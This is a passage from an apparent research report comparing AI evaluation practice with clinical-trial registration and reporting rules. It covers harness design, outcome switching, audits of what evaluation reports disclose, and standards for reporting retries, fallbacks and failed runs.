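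This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tested it by varying only task length. Long tasks also don't always produce large differences. Vats and Golev found no gap between coding harnesses in some cases. The difference in scale is enough to explain the two percentages, whether or not length also matters.

### Locked harnesses, strongest harnesses and grids

The simplest way to compare models is to run them all in the same harness. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, compare this to testing two wing shapes in the same wind tunnel instead of on different aircraft. They would standardise the prompts, memory, tool interface and environment while leaving companies free to develop their own products.

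Testing with a locked harness supports the claim that one model beats another with that harness. The wind tunnel analogy is weaker for broader claims, because developers train models to work with particular kinds of memory and tools. OpenAI says it trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so a harness that deletes this reasoning affects them differently from a model trained without it. HAL's generalist scaffold would have been an especially poor choice for testing o3 on software repair. With that scaffold, o3 scored 0% and DeepSeek R1 scored 6%, while with SWE-Agent, o3 scored 46% and R1 scored 0%.

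Making a harness completely uniform across models is also hard. Zhu and colleagues point out that OpenAI and Google accept different formats for describing tools, so a harness needs either separate descriptions or one limited to what both accept. Some models make tool calls through a built-in interface, while others write them as text for the harness to interpret. A strict parser may reject a call with a misplaced comma that a more tolerant parser would repair.

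Adding more tasks does not correct for an unrepresentative harness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates how much agent results vary because some models suit particular tasks (a standard deviation of 0.88) and because some suit particular scaffolds on a given benchmark (0.55). Averaging over 100 tasks reduces the first variance from 0.77 to less than 0.01. The second stays at 0.30 however many tasks there are, because they all use the same scaffold, and only testing with other scaffolds can reduce it.

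The second approach is to use the strongest harness for each model, which suits questions about dangerous capabilities. A success shows that the model can do the task with that help, even if it fails with other harnesses. A failure is weaker evidence that the model can't do the task, since a better harness or a larger budget might have worked. The results also don't show which model is better in general, because one developer may have worked much harder on its harness.

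This approach can also make scores too high. Epoch AI warns that customising the harness for each model risks fitting it to the test. If an evaluator tries ten equally good harnesses once each, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best score will be about 2.3 points too high on average by luck alone. Choosing the harness on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another avoids this bias.

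The third approach is a factorial design, which tests every model with every harness, as Gringras did. Zhang and colleagues suggest using at least two models and two harnesses, with the same tasks, environment and stopping rules. This design can show whether one model stays ahead when the harness changes, and whether a harness helps every model or only some. Neither of the other approaches can separate these effects.

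Repeated runs are essential because, with only one run per model-harness combination, an interaction between the two can't be distinguished from noise. *MedicalHarness* therefore reports variation between runs separately. It also defines a "harness share", which adds the interaction to the harness's own effect. On Zhang and colleagues' averaged scores, this share would be 97%. But the interaction belongs equally to the model, and a "model share" calculated the same way would be 12%. The two shares add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction. Differences in points, with confidence intervals and a count of clear reversals, are easier to interpret than either share.

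A grid's results apply most directly to the models and harnesses in it. Running a grid also multiplies costs, although they need not be prohibitive. Zhang and colleagues list costs of about $216 for their grid, while Kapoor and colleagues estimated that testing Claude Opus 4.1 on a single web-browsing benchmark would cost about $20,000. If a full grid is too expensive, evaluators can publish a score from a locked harness for comparing models and a separate score from a stronger harness for judging capability. ARC Prize has said it will do this for ARC-AGI-3 and label each result clearly.

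## What registration and reporting rules did for clinical trials

Since the mid-1990s, journals, funders and regulators have built up rules to expose decisions that researchers make late in a clinical trial, such as what to measure or which patients to count. Under these rules, researchers write a detailed protocol, register it publicly before they enrol patients, log departures from it, and publish a report that accounts for everyone who took part. Studies of the rules' effects show that they have made problems much easier to see, but the evidence that they prevent problems is weaker.

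### An invented trial under the rules

Suppose researchers want to know whether a new drug prevents heart attacks and deaths. They plan to enrol 1,000 patients with heart disease and give the drug to 500 chosen at random and a placebo to the other 500.

Researchers start by writing a protocol, usually following the SPIRIT (Standard Protocol Items: Recommendations for Interventional Trials) checklist. *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) lists 34 items that a protocol should cover. For each outcome, researchers should specify what they will measure and when, and how they will analyse and combine the measurements. For example, "the proportion of patients who die or have a heart attack within 24 months" is specific enough, but "better heart health" is too vague. The protocol should also cover when a patient has to stop the drug, which other treatments patients may take,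 and what data the researchers will still collect from people who stop. It should define who is included in each analysis and how the researchers will handle missing data.

Next, the researchers enter the main points in a public registry. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry, opened in 2000 and keeps earlier versions of each entry. According to *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors ruled in 2005 that its journals would consider a trial only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling patients. Thousands of journals now claim to follow this policy. Registration is now also a legal requirement in the United States and Europe (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, *RegCheck*, 2026).

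During a trial, patients miss visits, nurses give the wrong dose and laboratories lose samples. The European Medicines Agency's edition of the *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), most of which took effect in July 2025, sets Europe's rules for handling such deviations. The investigator, who runs the trial at one site, should document every deviation. The sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the whole trial, sets the criteria for which deviations are "important". The investigator has to explain the important ones and try to stop them from happening again.

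A protocol deviation is important if it might significantly affect the reliability of the data or a patient's rights, safety or well-being. FDA's *Protocol Deviations for Clinical Investigations of Drugs, Biological Products, and Devices* (2024) takes this definition from ICH's E3 guideline on study reports. FDA's examples include giving a patient the wrong treatment, breaking the randomisation scheme and failing to collect data on a main outcome. A visit slightly outside the planned dates would normally be minor. *Protocol Deviations* (Shah, 2026) still described FDA's guidance as a draft in March 2026.

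Grading deviations keeps the serious ones from getting lost in a long list. FDA warns that logging every lapse, such as a missing signature on a staff list, would inflate the count. It also wants sponsors to review minor deviations, because many of the same type may deserve a higher grade. Sponsors can also set tolerance limits in advance. In the heart trial, they might decide that if more than 5% of patients have no recorded outcome, they will look for a fault in how the trial is run. Under the ICH guideline, they should report any breach of these limits and what they did about it.

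Regulators and ethics boards see most of these records. Under FDA's draft, sponsors discuss the important deviations in the study report they submit, list the affected patients by site, and supply data on all deviations, marking each as important or not. Journal readers, however, depend on the published article.

Researchers use CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) when they write the article reporting a trial's results. The current version, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), has a 30-item checklist and a flow diagram. The diagram shows how many patients the researchers assigned to each group, how many received the treatment, how many left and why, and how many were included in the analysis.

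### How the same patients can give three verdicts

The flow diagram matters because the treatment of people who depart from the protocol can decide the result. Suppose the heart trial ends like this:

| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients assigned | 500 | 500 |
| Stopped treatment early | 100 | 20 |
| Deaths and heart attacks among those who stopped | 35 | 4 |
| Deaths and heart attacks among those who continued | 40 | 71 |

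Each group had 75 deaths and heart attacks, but the researchers could report any of three results.

| Method of counting | Drug | Placebo | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients, by original group | 15.0% | 15.0% | No effect |
| Only patients who continued treatment | 10.0% | 14.8% | The drug helps |
| All patients, with stopping as a bad outcome | 28.0% | 18.2% | The drug harms |

Both differences are statistically significant. The apparent benefit could arise even if the drug does nothing for the heart. If side effects drove the sickest patients to stop taking it, excluding them from the analysis would leave a healthier group to compare with the placebo patients.

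The right method depends on the estimand, and the checklists leave that choice to the researchers. Under SPIRIT, they should make it before they have results, and under CONSORT, they should show who is missing. Reporting that five times as many patients stopped taking the drug as stopped taking the placebo gives readers good reason to ask what happened to those patients. If readers saw only 10.0% and 14.8%, they might believe that the drug works.

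### What changed in 2025

One group updated the SPIRIT and CONSORT checklists together, after surveying 317 people in three rounds and holding a meeting of 30 experts. Chan and colleagues report that the group added two items to the 2013 version of SPIRIT, revised five, and deleted or merged five. CONSORT dates from 1996 and was updated in 2001 and 2010. For the 2025 version, the group added seven items, completely revised three and deleted one.

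Both now have a section on open science, which covers registration, access to the protocol and statistical analysis plan, data sharing and conflicts of interest. CONSORT also has new items on who each analysis includes, how researchers handled missing data, how they actually delivered the treatment and what other care patients received. Another item asks researchers to give reasons for important changes made after the trial began, and now explicitly includes outcomes and analyses they had not planned.

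These additions make the results of a disrupted trial easier to interpret, but they don't improve the trial itself. Hopewell and colleagues write that CONSORT is not meant for assessing quality. A trial that compared a new drug with an old one at a dose too low to work could satisfy all 30 items. Its report would at least give the dose, so a specialist could spot the problem.

### Fewer positive results in large heart trials

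The best-known evidence for registration comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease with funding from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the main result a trial is designed to measure, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published in 2000 or later. All of the later trials but none of the earlier ones were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

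Registration could cause such a drop by stopping researchers from choosing their primary outcome after seeing the results. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to call any of those measures primary, 48% to 56% of the trials could have reported a success, close to the earlier rate of 57%. The range depends on whether the 12 include the two trials that succeeded on their primary outcome. Selection could therefore account for the whole difference, though this does not show that the earlier researchers chose their outcomes in this way.

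The Coronary Drug Project, one of the earlier trials, shows how much the choice of follow-up period can matter. It found no reduction in deaths during its planned follow-up. Kaplan and Irvin counted the trial as null on that basis, but they say a later, unplanned follow-up would have shown a significant benefit for niacin.

Kaplan and Irvin also considered other explanations. The share of trials that used a placebo hardly changed, rising from 60% to 64%, which suggests that newer drugs didn't face tougher competition. Unpublished failures are an unlikely cause, since NHLBI trials of this size are nearly always published, and hiding failures would make success look more common.

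Another possibility is that the later trials measured outcomes that were harder to improve. Many of the earlier trials measured something indirect, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, which a drug can improve without saving lives. Sorting the published list of trials by type of outcome can test this. One earlier trial combined events with an indirect measure and is counted here under events.

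| Primary outcome | Benefit, before 2000 | Benefit, 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, heart attacks and other events | 7 of 14 | 1 of 21 |
| Indirect measures | 10 of 16 | 1 of 4 |
| All trials | 17 of 30 | 2 of 25 |

The later trials used indirect measures less often, but the success rate also fell sharply among trials that counted deaths and other events. The change in measures therefore explains little of the overall drop.

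Timing is a bigger problem for the registration theory. Kaplan and Irvin recorded whether a trial had been registered before publication, but publication can come years after the first patient enrolled. Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so most of them were probably registered after they had started. Thirteen were published before 2005, the year of the editors' rule. Late registration can still commit researchers to an outcome before anyone sees the results, but it provides much less protection than registration before enrolment.

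Every trial published before 2000 was unregistered and every later one was registered, so no analysis of these 55 trials can separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit. NHLBI also became directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot call the relationship causal.

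Other large trials succeed more often than the later heart trials did. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 very large trials, 33 of which (27.5%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. These trials tested different treatments, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the later heart trials' 8% success rate is unusually low and that other fields should not expect as large a drop.

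### Outcome switching

Published papers often don't match their registered plans, which suggests that registration does not always prevent researchers from choosing their outcomes late. Outcome switching means replacing, dropping, promoting or adding outcomes without telling the reader.

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. For each of the 67 trials, they compared the outcomes in the paper with those in a protocol dated before the trial started, or with the registry entry if they found no such protocol. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper declared the change.

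Even by this standard, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) needed a correction. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes, more than five per trial, without identifying them as new. So many additions are hard to reconcile with two editors' argument that their journals lacked the space to report every planned outcome.

The changes could be subtle. In a trial of a hepatitis C treatment, the researchers had planned to report how many patients were free of detectable virus four weeks after treatment ended, but the paper gave the figure for the fourth week of a 12-week treatment. A drug that suppresses a virus while patients are taking it may still fail to cure them. When Goldacre and colleagues called the planned outcome missing, the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*) replied that it was there, apparently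 confusing the two dates.

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The table gives the results by journal.

| Journal | Trials with a public protocol from before the start | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NEJM* | 19 of 22 | 27 of 28 | 0 of 20 |
| *JAMA* | 7 of 13 | 18 of 22 | 0 of 11 |
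| *The Lancet* | 3 of 24 | 24 of 34 | 16 of 20 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 0 of 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| *BMJ* | 0 of 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

All five journals were on CONSORT's list of endorsers, but *NEJM* told the team that it had never required authors to comply. *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish the letters.

CONSORT lets researchers change a planned outcome as long as they say so and explain why. This already addresses a fair point from the editors of *Annals*, who objected that planning outcomes in advance "is not an altar at which to worship", because experience sometimes shows that a planned measure was a poor one. However, the papers identified only about 14% of their new outcomes as new.

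The editors' other objection, that the discrepancies did not change the interpretation of the trials they had reviewed, is stronger. Goldacre and colleagues did not assess whether the changes made treatments look better, and they accept that many would not have altered the main finding. The 58 faulty reports therefore did not necessarily reach wrong conclusions. For evidence on which outcomes switching favours, Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier systematic review. In the studies that examined this question, switching favoured statistically significant outcomes in about half of the trials.

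The problem extends well beyond these five journals. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* combined the results of 70 articles that had checked the primary outcomes of 6,314 studies, and estimated that 29% to 37% of studies had at least one discrepancy. Its estimate for secondary outcomes, based on fewer studies, was 50% to 75%. An earlier review, *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, had found a median of 31% for primary outcomes.

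The rates behind these averages vary widely between articles, and a new article of the same kind could reasonably find a rate anywhere from 10% to 68%. *Outcome Discrepancies and Selective Reporting*, for example, found primary outcome discrepancies in only 18% of 137 trials in five leading journals. Many of the articles did not record whether authors had disclosed the changes, so the combined estimate includes some acceptable changes.

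Many discrepancies between trial registrations and published papers concern when an outcome is measured. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found a major discrepancy in 76 of 285 trials (27%) on diseases of the gut and liver. In 21 of the 76, a registered primary outcome was missing from the paper. In another 32, the paper and the registry gave different times for assessing the outcome. This is why SPIRIT and CONSORT call for a time point for every outcome as well as the name of the measure.

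Vague registrations make it impossible to check whether a trial reported the outcome it planned to. In *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration*, 26% of 413 trials had a primary outcome that differed from the registered one, and another 13% had registered an outcome too loosely to compare. A researcher who registers "improvement in symptoms" can report almost any measure of symptoms later without contradicting the plan.

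### Whether endorsing CONSORT improves reports

Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, reviewed 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. They compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that did not, using 27 measures of how completely papers described their trials. The endorsing journals did better on 25 measures, but only five differences were statistically significant at the strict level the team had chosen.

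Papers in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to describe adequately how the researchers kept the next patient's group secret until that patient had enrolled, the largest significant gain for a single item. Without such secrecy, a doctor could steer healthier patients towards the new drug. These papers were also about 60% more likely to explain how the researchers had set the sample size and generated the random sequence. Descriptions of the treatments were equally complete in endorsing and non-endorsing journals.

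These gains are relative, and Turner and colleagues concluded that reporting was still inadequate even in journals that endorsed the checklist. None of the evaluations assigned journals at random to endorse CONSORT. Journals that endorse it may have better editors and attract more careful authors, and reporting may have been improving everywhere. Three of the review team's five members disclosed that they led the CONSORT group, so the team had a stake in the result.

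The size of the effect is also hard to interpret because a journal could count as endorsing CONSORT merely by recommending it in its instructions to authors, and few journals published details of whether anyone checked that authors followed it. The comparison therefore gives a realistic estimate of CONSORT's effect when editors don't enforce it, but probably underestimates the effect it could have if they rejected papers that ignored it.

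Reporting can also be complete without being accurate. A paper can describe its random sequence in detail and still leave out the outcome the researchers planned to measure. *COMPare* found outcome switching in journals that CONSORT listed as endorsers, so endorsement does not prevent it.

### Which parts of the system seem to work

No study has tested the parts of this system one at a time, but compliance varies between them. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* traced 559 published trials back to the registries. Only four (0.7%) had not registered, 92 (16.5%) had registered after the trial was over, and 74 (13.2%) had given no clear primary outcome. Of the remaining 389, 130 changed a primary outcome between registration and publication. The other 259, or 46% of the total, had registered a clear primary outcome in time and reported the same one in the paper.

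Compliance is almost complete for registration numbers but poor for the rules that take real work to check. A likely reason is this difference in effort. An editor can see at a glance whether a paper has a registration number. Checking the registration date takes another minute, and judging whether the outcome is clear requires some expertise. Goldacre and colleagues needed between one and seven hours per trial to compare all the outcomes in the plan with those in the paper.

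Few people check a trial's published report against its registry entry. Cummins and colleagues cite a survey in which only 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial's registry entry in the previous two years. *NEJM* told the *COMPare* team that interested readers could compare the documents for themselves. Readers can do this, but each of them would have to repeat several hours of checking.

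Giving peer reviewers the registration details of the papers they review does not seem to be enough. In one trial, this did not reduce discrepancies between the registrations and the papers. In a feasibility study, another team assigned one reviewer specifically to look for discrepancies. That approach is more promising because it makes someone responsible for the check, but a feasibility study does not establish whether it reduces discrepancies.

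Access to the full protocol may also help, perhaps because researchers are more careful when anyone can look up their original plan. In the *COMPare* table, the journals rank in the same order for public protocols as for correctly reported primary outcomes, with *NEJM* first on both. But *Annals* and the *BMJ* contributed only eight trials between them, and some of the extra discrepancies at journals with fewer public protocols could come from poor registry entries. Goldacre and colleagues had to use the registry entry where there was no protocol, and the *Annals* editors complained that such entries are often vague or out of date.

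Dated public plans made this checking possible, whatever their effect on authors. Without them, Goldacre and colleagues could not have distinguished outcomes the researchers had planned from ones they added later. Flow diagrams also help readers check a paper, because the numbers in them have to add up. Among the heart trials, Kaplan and Irvin reported flow diagrams in 5 of 30 papers from before 2000 and 14 of 25 from afterwards.

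Funders and regulators have more power than journals to act on what trial records show. NHLBI paid for the heart trials, worked directly on most of the later ones, and adopted registration early. All of the later papers named a primary outcome, compared with 23 of the 30 earlier ones. FDA can go further, and may conclude from a trial's deviations that its data are not good enough to support an application. Journal editors usually see a trial only when it is over, and *COMPare* found that journals did not publish most of the letters pointing out errors.

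## What AI evaluation reports disclose and what standards ask of them

Goldacre and colleagues could detect outcome switching in clinical trials because the trial researchers had filed public plans. AI evaluators rarely publish a plan, so auditors have asked the simpler question of whether a published report contains enough detail for a reader to work out how the evaluators ran the test. Since 2025, four groups have checked this in samples ranging from three documents to about 100,000 scores. They found that reports usually lack enough detail, and that harness details are among those most often missing.

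### Three developers' reports on chemical and biological risks

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a checklist for the reports that developers publish with new models. It covers benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. After consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, they settled on 28 questions, some of which apply only to certain kinds of test.

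*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM checklist to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports date from April to June 2025, before STREAM existed. For most tests, two analysts independently marked each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. All three authors then settled the disagreements and sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

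The o3 report at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The Claude report's best result was 11 of 23, and the Gemini report's was 5 of 19. Together, the three reports at least partly satisfied 16 of 23 criteria, so each developer could improve a good deal by copying the others. None satisfied the other seven. No report gave full details of elicitation, printed an example question, or stated concretely which results would have changed its conclusion.

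The format of a test can hide a difference between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which models troubleshoot laboratory procedures, that had one correct choice per question. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model has to find every correct choice. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI did state which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. Still, a reader of that report could easily have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of troubleshooting.

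Reed and colleagues chose companies because their reports were unusually detailed, so reports from the rest of the industry were probably worse at the time. All three researchers also helped write STREAM, and they accept that other people could reasonably score some items differently.

### Twelve benchmark papers

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) began with two reports that gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model. The testers had used different scaffolds, and the official scaffold had since received a new version label. After an afternoon of reading, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi still didn't know which score to cite.

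They then audited the papers that introduced 12 well-known benchmarks, eight for agents and four older ones with fixed questions or short programming tasks. One auditor read each paper and its code repository and scored each of five kinds of information as 0, 0.5 or 1. The table shows the averages.

| Information | Agent benchmarks | Older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
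| Harness | 0.44 | – |
| Model and sampling settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| **Overall** | **0.38** | **0.66** |

No paper got full marks for reporting its harness, but seven of the eight got half marks. Full marks required a digest, a fingerprint computed from the contents of the agent's software environment. Several papers gave only a label such as "latest", which can point to different software a year later. This is a strict test, because a paper could describe its tools and stopping rules quite well and still fail it.

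The harness score of 0.44 slightly raises the average for agent benchmarks, from 0.36 to 0.38, although Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that it lowers the average. The gap between the two groups comes from cost, failures and the version of the benchmark.

AgentBench was the only agent benchmark to get full marks for its breakdown of failures. Its paper reports how many runs exceeded a limit, gave an answer in an invalid format or took an invalid action. Readers need counts like these to work out how much a score depends on how evaluators handle unreadable and unfinished answers.

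The individual scores are fairly rough. By the audit's estimate, a second auditor could change two or three of them, and the first auditor seems to have applied the rules unevenly. The SWE-bench and AgentBench papers both give the sampling method and the number of attempts, and neither names the software that ran the open models. Yet SWE-bench got half marks for its settings and AgentBench got full marks. Full marks for settings would raise SWE-bench's overall score from 0.20 to 0.30. The audit also covers only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, and reports of later results may disclose more.

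### Missing dates and settings in thousands of papers

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) searched a database of research papers for tests of named language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. It included 18,574 papers published since 2022 and retrieved the full text of 4,766. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then looked for the date of each evaluation, with instructions not to infer it from the submission or publication date. The model produced a usable result for 4,757 papers, of which 877 (18.4%) gave an evaluation date. The share was 28% in medicine and 5% in coding.

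Test dates matter because a product can change while its name stays the same, as Fable 5 did when Anthropic changed its safeguards. Missing dates also make the main estimate in *Frontier Lag*, of how far the tested models lagged behind the best model available at the time, less certain. Where a paper gave no test date, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication, which gave a median lag of 10.45 points on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. The median lag was 14.84 points if they assumed no delay and 3.83 points if they assumed a year.

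Papers often omitted other settings too. Where the setting applied, 71.9% of papers described their prompting strategy, 21.2% reported whether the model's reasoning mode was on, and 5.6% reported whether the model had tools. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) disclosed every setting that applied to them. That share rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in early 2026.

Of the abstracts, 52.5% also drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the model tested. Gringras and Salahshoor describe a hypothetical paper that tests GPT-4o mini without tools or reasoning and concludes that language models "fail at clinical diagnosis". A reader could not tell that the result might depend on the set-up.

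Only about a quarter of the papers had a retrievable full text, and those papers may not be typical. These figures would also understate disclosure if the coding model overlooked dates in long methods sections. *Frontier Lag* also cites a study of 159 medical papers in leading journals, 50.9% of which gave the date, so the rate depends heavily on the sample.

Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, combined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models from leaderboards, evaluation software and volunteers into one database. They then checked whether the results included the minimum settings needed to repeat a test. These were the temperature and maximum output length for every test, plus the harness, evaluation plan and limits on each run for agent tests. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of these settings. The evaluation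 plan and the limits were both missing for every agent test.

In 180 cases where developers and outside evaluators had tested the same model on the same benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outside evaluators' entries contained 16.6% of them. Such comparisons are rare because 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one source. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, the difference between their scores exceeded a 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Because so few settings were reported, it is hard to tell whether the harness caused these differences.

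The 96.5% figure probably overstates how much is unpublished, because a developer may give the temperature in a technical report that the database's software never reads. None of the 635 benchmarks in the database has a link to a preregistration, but that may also reflect the database's sources, since preregistered evaluations such as Gringras's scaffold experiment exist.

Evidence conflicts on whether disclosure is improving. Reed and colleagues had the impression that developers' reports were becoming more detailed. Gringras and Salahshoor point to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, on which the average score has fallen from 58 to 40. That index measures developers' openness in general, so both could be true.

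### What an audit of texts can miss

This kind of audit finds omissions, but it can't show whether the missing details affected the evaluation results. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi stress that a paper scoring 0.20 in the audit may describe careful work by people who didn't write everything down.

A complete report can still be wrong, which is more worrying for a safety evaluation. An auditor with a checklist would have given Gringras's February paper full credit for naming Gemini 3 Pro, even though an older model had produced some of the answers. A reader could detect this kind of error from the logs or code, but not from a well-written methods section.

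Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi report finding no false statements in the 12 papers. This is only mildly reassuring, because they didn't rerun anything, so they could have noticed a false statement only if a paper contradicted itself or its repository.

Each of the four groups also measured disclosure against its own list. A longer or stricter list produces a lower score, so the overall percentages are hard to compare. It is more informative that the groups found much the same weakness using quite different lists. Evaluators usually disclose which model and benchmark they used, but they disclose much less about the tools, limits and software around the model.

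### What the standards ask for

Several organisations have published standards or guidance that could improve disclosure. The table summarises what they ask about how a test is run, and shows whether anyone has to comply.

| Document | Applies to | What it asks about the test | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Chemical and biological benchmarks | Exact model version, active safeguards, elicitation, number of runs | Voluntary |
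| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks | Practices for planning, running and reporting a test | Voluntary draft |
| International Network's best practices | Automated tests of capabilities | Model version, provider, settings, safeguards, full logs | Voluntary |
| OpenAI's playbook | Tests by outside evaluators | A harness that suits the claim, with retries counted as part of it | Voluntary |
| Evaluation Cards | Published benchmark results | Sampling settings; harness, plan and limits for agents | Voluntary |
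| *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* | Trials with human participants | Fixed model version, preregistration, shared data and code | Voluntary proposal |
| EU code of practice | General-purpose AI models | Valid and reproducible evaluations | Binding only on developers who sign |

The EU code comes closest to law. Signing is voluntary, but developers who sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the International Network, the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. That means the evaluator should be right about what caused the result, and the result should apply outside the test and come out the same when someone repeats the test. An undisclosed change of model could violate all three requirements, but whether evaluators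 have to report one depends on how regulators interpret these broad terms.

In the United States, NIST published AI 800-2 as a draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. In July, the International Network was still referring evaluators to the draft, among other documents, for advice on scaffolds and on the closed environments in which agents run. On 24 November, NIST invited comments on another draft in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). That draft covers how to evaluate uplift, which usually means how much AI improves people's performance.

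The International Network's own guidance has the most practical advice on record-keeping. It says evaluators should keep complete logs of the model's work and the judging model's decisions, record the provider and exact code version, and mark each log as a debugging, development or final run. The label would help an outsider check that nobody had picked the best of several attempts. The guidance also tells evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on one set of questions and report scores from another. It suggests an initial split of 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test.

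However, the network asks evaluators to "document" and "retain" much more than it asks them to publish, so an evaluator could follow nearly all of this advice and still publish only a single percentage. The advice also does not cover the interpretation of results, agents, tests of safeguards or tests of how models tend to behave, although the network says many of the practices apply to agents.

Ghosh and colleagues chose to have their system show readers which fields are missing, without giving grades or setting a minimum. They argue, plausibly, that people seldom adopt forms they have to fill in by hand. But the clinical record suggests that voluntary standards have modest effects, since trial reports remained inadequate even in journals that endorsed CONSORT.

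### Retries, fallbacks and failed runs

These documents most often cover the model's version, its settings and, in some form, the harness. They contain far less about what happens during a run.

OpenAI's playbook lists retries as part of the harness, but STREAM's checklist has no question about them. The International Network warns that the number of attempts affects pass@k and recommends software that handles errors in a standard way, but it sets no rule for disclosing how often a call was repeated. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's template has a field for the number of passes per task. An evaluator whose harness automatically repeats refused requests could truthfully enter "1" there. Nothing in the template would reveal those retries, even though they can lower a model's refusal rate.

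Reporting standards miss fallbacks in a similar way. STREAM and the International Network both ask evaluators to report which safeguards were active. For Claude Fable 5, the answer would be "all of them" both with and without the fallback, yet Vals AI's GPQA Diamond scores for the two setups were very different. Readers also need to know how many items were flagged and what happened to them.

The International Network suggests that evaluators compare early results with published scores and investigate large differences, to catch providers that serve a faulty version of a model. A comparison between institutes did expose Singapore's faulty maths score, but this check only works if there is already a reliable published score on the same test. It may also lead evaluators to search hard for bugs behind surprising results but accept wrong results that look normal. Checking the name of the served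 model after every call avoids both problems.

When runs fail, the International Network tells evaluators to read the transcripts, sort the failures by type, record any problem they find and what they did about it, and consider whether to rerun the affected part. These notes would resemble the log of protocol deviations that investigators keep in a drug trial. But the Network doesn't ask evaluators to publish how many items they lost or reran. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi go further and include fields for the number of refusals, timeouts, tool errors and environment errors.

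Departures from the plan get the least attention. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers whether they preregistered the results that would have changed their conclusions. They also ask about changes to a benchmark's usual method, which are different from changes to the evaluator's own plan. Ghosh and colleagues include preregistration and mid-run adjustments in their framework, but their working system leaves such decisions to outside registries and provides only a field for a link. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists deviations from the plan among the details researchers often omit, but it applies to trials with people. CONSORT, by contrast, has an item on important changes after a trial begins.

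The gap may exist partly because most of these documents treat a test as a fixed set-up. Evaluators can describe a prompt or a token limit before they start, but they have to count retries, fallbacks, crashes and changes of plan as they happen.

Software can do most of the counting. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote additions for two open-source agent harnesses, each about 30 lines long, that save a structured record after every run. A harness already detects when it repeats a call or runs out of time, so adding fields for these events should take little work. If a researcher replaces a scorer halfway through, someone still has to write down why.

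### Reasons for secrecy and partial disclosure

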